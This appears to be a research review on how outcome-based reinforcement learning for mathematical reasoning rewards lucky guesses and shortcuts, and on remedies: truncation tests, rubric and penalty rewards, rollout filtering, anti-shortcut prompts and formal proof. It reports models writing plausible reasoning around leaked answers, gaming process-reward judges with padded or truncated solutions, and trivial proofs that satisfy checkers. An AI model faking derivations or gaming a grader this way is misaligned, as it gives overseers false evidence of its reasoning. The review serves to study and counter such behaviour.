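One of the 32 questions shows how subtle the judgement can be. Each row of a triangle of numbers begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is 1 more than the sum of the two above it. The solver must find the last digit of the sum of row 2,023. Gemini and Claude calculated sums until the last digit for row 21 matched the one for row 1, then claimed that the digits repeat. A match alone doesn't prove that they repeat, since rows 2 and 4 also share a last digit but rows 3 and 5 do not.

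The claim is nevertheless true, and the proof is short. If S(n) is the sum of row n, then

S(n) = 2S(n−1) + n − 2,

so each last digit depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of n. Both are the same at rows 1 and 21, so everything after that repeats. A strict reader will reject the solution without this argument, and a lenient one may treat it as too obvious to write down. Guidelines for an audit should settle such cases in advance.

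### Repeated attempts magnify guessing

Rates per solution understate the problem for pass@k, which needs only one correct answer in k attempts. With a guess rate of g, luck alone produces one with probability 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ:

| Guess rate | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 15% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

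Suppose a model can derive the answers to 10 of 30 questions and guesses each of the others correctly at a rate of 0.001 per attempt. The chance of at least one correct guess in 1,024 attempts is 0.64, so the model's expected pass@1,024 is (10 + 20 × 0.64)/30, or 76%, although it can derive only 33% of the answers.

Mang and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on AIME 2024. With 1,024 attempts, their outcome-trained model found the right answer to 57.9% of the questions, but Gemini accepted a solution for only 26.7%. Gemini tends to reject sound solutions, so the second figure may undercount questions with few correct attempts. It can also overcount questions with many lucky answers. If a judge accepts 3% of lucky answers and a question has 50 of them, the chance that it accepts at least one is 78%. An auditor who reports a verified pass@k should have people read the accepted solutions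 for any question that has only one or two.

Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check solutions by Llama and Qwen models that predate long written reasoning. They compared pass@k with best-of-N, in which a reward model scores N attempts and selects one. Pass@k gave many more correct answers, but a much larger share of them were false positives, so the gap between the two measures narrowed after human checking. Making more attempts raised accuracy without removing the false positives. On AIME questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a lower false-positive rate than a general model with 70 billion parameters.

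### Cutting the reasoning short

Reading a solution can't reveal whether the model had the answer before it wrote the reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) test for this. Like Yu and colleagues, they cut the reasoning at several points and make the model answer immediately, but they record how often that answer earns the reward. They plot this success rate against the share of the reasoning the model has seen, and the area under the curve is the solution's score.

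For example, suppose a model tries to answer after seeing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning. If its success rates are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, its average score is 0.36, and the answer appears to depend on most of the reasoning. If they are 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, its average score is 0.92, and the model could answer correctly 80% of the time after seeing a fifth of the text. A solution counts as suspicious if its score exceeds the average score of the same model before training.

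The researchers tested the method on loopholes they had planted. In one experiment, they trained a model on prompts that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The model learned to copy the answer and write plausible reasoning around it. On a question about arranging seven books, it wrote 2!·2!·3!·4 = 48. That product is 96, but 48 was the number in the prompt and the correct answer. To find out which solutions depended on the leak, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

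The truncation test achieved an F1 score close to 1.0 for a 3-billion-parameter model, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. The F1 score combines precision with the share of cases found, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The test also worked when only a quarter of the training questions contained the leak. Sorting the solutions by their truncation-test scores helped a language model identify the disguised answer as the cause. A developer could sort training questions in the same way and look for a feature that the high-scoring ones share, such as a request for a digit sum.

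Results on planted leaks may not apply to guessable questions. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that a model may not need its reasoning if it can guess the answer or work it out immediately, and they saw models rely less on written reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions. A high score shows that the answer was available early but doesn't show why, and the same is true of a correct answer in an answer-only probe. The model may have finished a sound derivation early and kept writing. If the untrained model already guesses well, the threshold will be too high, so setting it with questions of the same format that are known to be hard to guess is safer.

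The test also misses shortcuts that take up most of the written reasoning. When o3-mini extended a pattern from three terms of a sequence, it needed those terms before it could answer. A numerical search produces its result only at the end. Both can score as low as a proper derivation, so someone still has to read the solution to check for a proof.

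## Changing the reward or the instructions to favour derivation

An audit can count the false positives in a training set, but the outcome reward still credits them. A developer who can't replace the guessable questions can change the reward so that a sound solution earns more than a lucky one. They can also tell the model to derive its answer or say that it can't. Most of these methods need a second model to judge the reasoning, and the trained model can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Formal proof avoids this because a program checks the derivation, but someone first has to translate each question into a formal language.

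### Scoring solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a mark out of ten, based on a separate rubric for each problem. They built the reward in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the rubric. Its instructions require marks for checking conditions, for arguments that cover every case, and for explicit links between steps, whichever valid method the solver uses. The researchers dropped problems that Gemini itself answered incorrectly, which left about 9,000 of 10,000.
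2. Gemini marks a range of solutions against the rubrics. People who checked 1,320 of its marks disagreed with only 19.
3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learns to reproduce Gemini's marks, then scores the rollouts during training.

The sample rubric is for a proof that a quadrilateral is a square, and six of its ten marks are for proving enough properties. A solver who shows only that the four sides are equal loses some of those six marks, because the shape could be a rhombus. A rubric for the digit-sum question might give marks for reaching (n+1)(n+3) = 440 and for showing that 19 is the only positive solution. A rollout that found n = 28 would then lose marks despite its correct final answer.

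The researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems, one with the outcome reward and one with rubric marks. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 question, the rubric-trained copy found at least one sound solution for 62.6% of the questions, compared with the 26.7% reported earlier for the outcome-trained copy. When only the final answer had to be correct, the figures were 83.9% for the rubric-trained copy and 57.9% for the outcome-trained copy.

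Gemini judged which solutions were sound, but it had also written the rubrics and marked the examples the reward was based on, so the rubric-trained model might only have learned to produce solutions that Gemini would accept. The annotators who checked Gemini's verdicts found no sign of this. Gemini wrongly rejected 16% of the outcome-trained model's sound solutions and 17% of the rubric-trained model's. It wrongly accepted 8 of the outcome-trained model's 152 unsound solutions and 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153.

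However, typical solutions improved much less, judging by the annotators' verdicts. The annotators found no sound derivation behind 38% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's. The number of sound solutions in the sample rose from 251 to 304, mainly because the rubric-trained model gave more correct answers. The AIME improvement looks larger because one sound solution in 1,024 attempts is enough for a question to count.

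The reported 71% fall in miracle steps, from 175 cases to 50, may also overstate the improvement. Mang and colleagues left out false positives that Gemini had given a perfect mark, arguing that a rubric reward can't correct them. But training for high marks may well produce more unsound solutions with perfect marks, which would not be counted. In a separate test of the reward model, 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were false positives. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions leaving more room for slips.

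The experiment can't separate the value of the rubrics from the value of a strong teacher, because Gemini's judgement shaped the reward for only one of the two models. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this. They estimate that the natural comparison, having Gemini score every step directly, would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

### Paying less for a flawed success

A developer can also keep the final-answer check and reduce the reward when the reasoning behind a correct answer is flawed. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, use this reward:

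- 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning
- 1 − λ for a correct answer with flawed reasoning
- −1 for a wrong answer.

The penalty λ is normally 1, so a flawed success earns 0.

They chose a middle value because they think flawed successes help early in training, when a model that can't yet produce a complete solution may still learn from a partly valid one. Once the model can solve the problem properly, rewarding the flawed route only encourages it to keep using it. In a preliminary run that scored flawed successes as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but finished well ahead of one trained with the outcome reward. The researchers also found that flaws were most common on questions the model rarely answered correctly. This supports their account only indirectly, because it compares questions of different difficulty rather than different stages of training.

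GRPO makes the change from encouragement to discouragement automatically. Let s be the share of rollouts that are correct and sound, and w the share with wrong answers. With λ = 1, the average reward is s − w. A flawed success earns 0, so its advantage is positive while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and negative afterwards. The table gives the scores for two groups of 16 rollouts:

| Group | Sound success | Flawed success | Wrong answer |
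|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 4 flawed, 10 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 8 sound, 4 flawed, 4 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

An outcome reward would give sound and flawed successes the same score, +1.29 in the upper group and +0.58 in the lower one.

This change may never happen on a guessable question whose answer the model can't learn to derive. In the earlier four-option example, a lucky guess would score +1.16 and a sound solution +2.92. The sound solution has 2.5 times the weight, but lucky guesses are nearly five times as common.

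With a larger penalty, a flawed success starts to lose probability earlier, once s/w exceeds 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues compared several settings on a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 when this change came at two sound solutions per wrong answer, 36.8 at one and 39.6 at one half. The paper's λ values for these results don't match its formula, so the ratios are a safer guide. The earliest change gave the best result, which suggests that flawed successes stop being useful sooner than the default setting assumes.

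To find the flaws, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on solutions labelled by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. A yes/no verdict is easy to guess, so the judge lost part of its reward if it placed the error in the wrong step. On a test of solutions that all reached the correct answer, some of them flawed, it caught 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. The judge added less than 20% to the training time.

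In the main experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 29.5% to 33.5% on AIME 2025. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. This may be partly because the training questions were all mathematical, but the result suggests that a penalty is unlikely to make up for a guessable format.

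Qwen3-32B also supplied the labels for the judge used in training, so its measurement of these shares was not independent. People checked 20 correct answers per model on each test and found changes in the same direction. For AIME 2024, they found four flawed solutions before and two after, too few to confirm the size of the improvement.

### Filtering the rollouts

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, leave the outcome reward unchanged and control which rollouts the model learns from. Their method, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs and uses a process reward model to score every step. It keeps the correct rollouts with the highest average step scores, along with wrong rollouts chosen either at random or for their low step scores. It aims to keep equal numbers of correct and wrong rollouts, since a balanced group gives the strongest training signal.

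Suppose the method keeps 8 of 16 rollouts. If six of the 16 are correct, it keeps the best four and drops the two with the weakest steps. If only four are correct, it keeps them all, even if they are all lucky guesses. Four lucky guesses are typical when no rollout contains a derivation and the guess rate is 0.25. The filter therefore doesn't remove lucky guesses on the questions where they do the most harm.

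It is also fairly imprecise. In 2,000 solutions by an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the correct answers. Dropping the half of the correct solutions with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% for dropping half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions would therefore still have been flawed.

Even so, accuracy improved in every model family. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, in per cent:

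| Model | Outcome reward | Filter, wrong rollouts chosen at random | Filter, wrong rollouts chosen by step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Choosing wrong rollouts by step score hurt the Llama model, probably because the process reward model was trained on Qwen's solutions. The filter needs extra compute to generate more rollouts and score their steps, but it was still almost two points ahead when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same compute budget.

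The gain in reasoning was smaller. Claude found flaws in the reasoning behind 8% of the outcome-trained 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers and 6% of the filtered model's, down from 26% before training. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come from ordinary outcome training, as Wen and colleagues' theorem would predict. But when Ding and colleagues trained the same base model with an outcome reward, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% throughout. The two studies used different judges and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The results may also differ because Ding and colleagues trained on DAPO-Math-17K, whose integer answers can be easy to match by luck.

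### Telling the model not to take shortcuts

Changing the prompt requires no training. Ren and colleagues used what they had learned from expert labels to write four sets of instructions:

- The ban list names the forbidden shortcuts, such as extending a pattern from small cases without proof.
- The necessity prompt gives credit only if the reasoning proves that no other answer is possible.
- The guardrail prompt explains how the solution will be marked and allows exhaustive search where that is the intended method.
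- The pre-commitment prompt makes the model name its method before it starts, then label each key step as derived or guessed.

Each version also tells the model to abstain if it can't give a rigorous solution. Without that option, a model might present a shortcut as if it were rigorous.

Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered contest and expert-level questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The table gives percentages of 1,008 attempts per prompt:

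| Prompt | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Shortcuts | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Guardrail | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Ban list | 38.3 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Necessity | 37.6 | 34.1 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Pre-commitment | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

Forbidding shortcuts raised derivation-adjusted accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The gain should have been larger if the models could have derived the answers and used shortcuts only because they were easier. Ren and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts mostly concealed an inability to derive the answers, since the models gave up when they could no longer use them.

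That conclusion fits the hardest questions better than the contest questions. In contest mathematics, derivation-adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% with the necessity prompt, so the models could derive some answers that they would otherwise have guessed. In contest chemistry, it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% with the guardrail prompt, but that is only five more answers out of 42.

Pre-commitment, the strictest prompt, also suppressed sound answers. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 came from shortcuts and 3.4 from answers that the judge would have accepted. Nearly all the loss of sound answers came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's fell only from 43.2% to 42.6%. In physics, where the models had gained little from shortcuts, derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The guardrail prompt looks like the best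 compromise, because it removed almost half of the shortcuts with no overall loss of sound answers.

The fall in shortcuts may be smaller than it appears. The prompts and the judge draw on the same expert labels, so the instructions describe fairly precisely what the judge checks for. A model could simply present a guess more carefully. The judge missed many shortcuts under the standard prompt, and its error rates under the new prompts are unknown.

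These results also concern how models answer questions, not how training changes them. An outcome reward is 0 for abstaining and averages g for guessing, so training would soon teach the model to stop abstaining. A small reward for abstaining could prevent this, but Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments suggest that it should stay below the success rate of the model's attempted derivations.

### Can a model game the judge?

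When a judge mistakenly rewards a habit, training reinforces it. DeepSeek-AI scored only the final answer partly for this reason. The same problem has since occurred in several experiments with process rewards, though the habits differed.

Ye and colleagues compared their filter with the more common approach of adding the average step score to the outcome reward. With that approach, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of easy steps, which raised the average. Its accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone, at 47.3% instead of 49.9% for the larger Qwen model and 15.7% instead of 23.6% for Llama.

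In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), a similar reward had the opposite effect on length. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions with images wrote shorter solutions with fewer steps, and again did worse than with the outcome reward alone. The process reward model had learned from examples in which the steps after an error usually counted as wrong. It therefore tended to give later steps low scores, which shorter solutions avoided.

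Ding and colleagues tried to discourage missing derivations by rewarding the proportion of steps before the first error. But their model left out the steps in which it had low confidence, so its solutions skipped the difficult parts.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found that such a reward can improve the answers while making the reasoning worse. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school problems and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched calculations in the reference solution. Its accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on final answers. But among 45 solutions examined more closely, 22% of its reasoning was logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model. The paper's abstract reports the reverse. A reward with 90% of the weight on the steps and 10% on the final answer gave 61.1%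 accuracy and valid reasoning in 60% of the sample. The sample was small, and the reward was based on matching individual calculations to the reference solution, not on whether the whole argument was valid.

A safer design uses the judge only to decide how much reward a correct answer gets. Under the penalty of Ding and colleagues, a model that fools the judge can get the full reward for a correct answer, but it still gets −1 for a wrong one. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* uses nearly the same rule, reducing the reward for a correct answer if the step scores drop sharply at some point. It uses drops because they stayed informative during training when the scores themselves had become unreliable. This version did better than the outcome reward alone.

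Such a rule limits the damage from a poor judge but can't make up for a high guess rate. Suppose a developer rewards only correct answers that a judge accepts, and the judge, like the panel of Ren and colleagues, misses 39% of shortcuts and wrongly rejects 17% of sound solutions. In the four-option example, false positives would fall from 83% to 69% of rewarded rollouts. Lowering the guess rate to 0.01 would reduce the share to 16% without any judge. Judges may catch bare guesses more easily than that panel caught strong models' shortcuts, but training would then favour the guesses that are hardest to catch.

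### Formal proof

In a proof language such as Lean, a solver writes a proof of a precise statement and a program checks that every step follows. If the reward depends on this check, a guess or a pattern extended from three cases earns nothing without a proof, and confident wording has no effect.

The check shows that the argument is valid, but the solver may not have used the intended method. For the digit-sum question, a formal proof could show that n must be below 20 and then test the remaining values one at a time. That is a complete derivation even though it avoids the factorisation.

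The harder problem is turning a question into a statement. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe three ways to do this, each with a drawback:

- Put the answer in the statement, for example "if n satisfies the equation, its digits add up to 10". The solver then has nothing to guess, but nothing to find either.
- Leave a blank for the answer. The solver must then edit the statement, which standard automated provers can't do.
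- Ask for a proof that an answer exists. This keeps the question open but can allow a trivial proof.

Suppose the question is to find all real x with x² − 4 = 0, and the formal version requires a proof that a set of solutions exists. The solver can offer "the set of all x with x² − 4 = 0". Lean accepts this because it is true by definition, but the solver has not found 2 or −2. A yes/no question can fail in a similar way. If the question is whether an integer with some property exists, and the formal statement is "either such an integer exists or it does not", the solver can prove the statement in one line of logic without determining whether the integer exists.

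Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness when the formal version states only that one of the options is true. An earlier example asked whether x₁x₂ was greater than, equal to or less than y₁y₂. One of the three must hold for any two real numbers, so a solver could prove the formal version without using the definitions of y₁ and y₂. The formal version is therefore worse than the original format, where a guesser had only a one in three chance of being right.

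Hirtz and colleagues propose to close these gaps by requiring an explicit object along with the proof. For the quadratic, the solver must supply a finite list, such as 2 and −2, and prove that it is complete. For a multiple-choice question, the solver must name an option and prove it correct, so a lucky choice alone earns no reward. The checker must also forbid certain non-constructive definitions, which would let the solver claim to have an object without producing it.

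Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question. A translation that omits a condition may still compile, leaving the solver with a statement that may be easier than the original or false. Hirtz and colleagues tested this on 300 questions from Omni-MATH. When a model translated each question as a whole, without seeing a solution, it inserted a guessed answer in 70.9% of its statements. Of its rejected translations, 80.6% were mathematically false, so no solver could have earned a reward for them.

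Their system, Sage, divides the translation into stages and repairs it using error messages from Lean and criticism from a language model. Sage reduced inserted answers to 2.7%. When it also had a worked solution, which many training sets include, 77.3% of its translations compiled and passed a separate check of their meaning. A newer base model raised this to 85.7%. The remaining questions would need more attempts or human correction, and solvers would have to learn to write their proofs in Lean.

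Formal proof therefore still depends on a fallible judge, but the judge examines each question once before training instead of every rollout. Sage's judge agreed with human experts on 71.1% of 45 deliberately difficult translations. People can inspect and correct the translations in advance, which is impossible for millions of rollouts. A fault they miss can still cause trouble, particularly if many statements share it, because the model can then learn one trivial proof that works for all of them.
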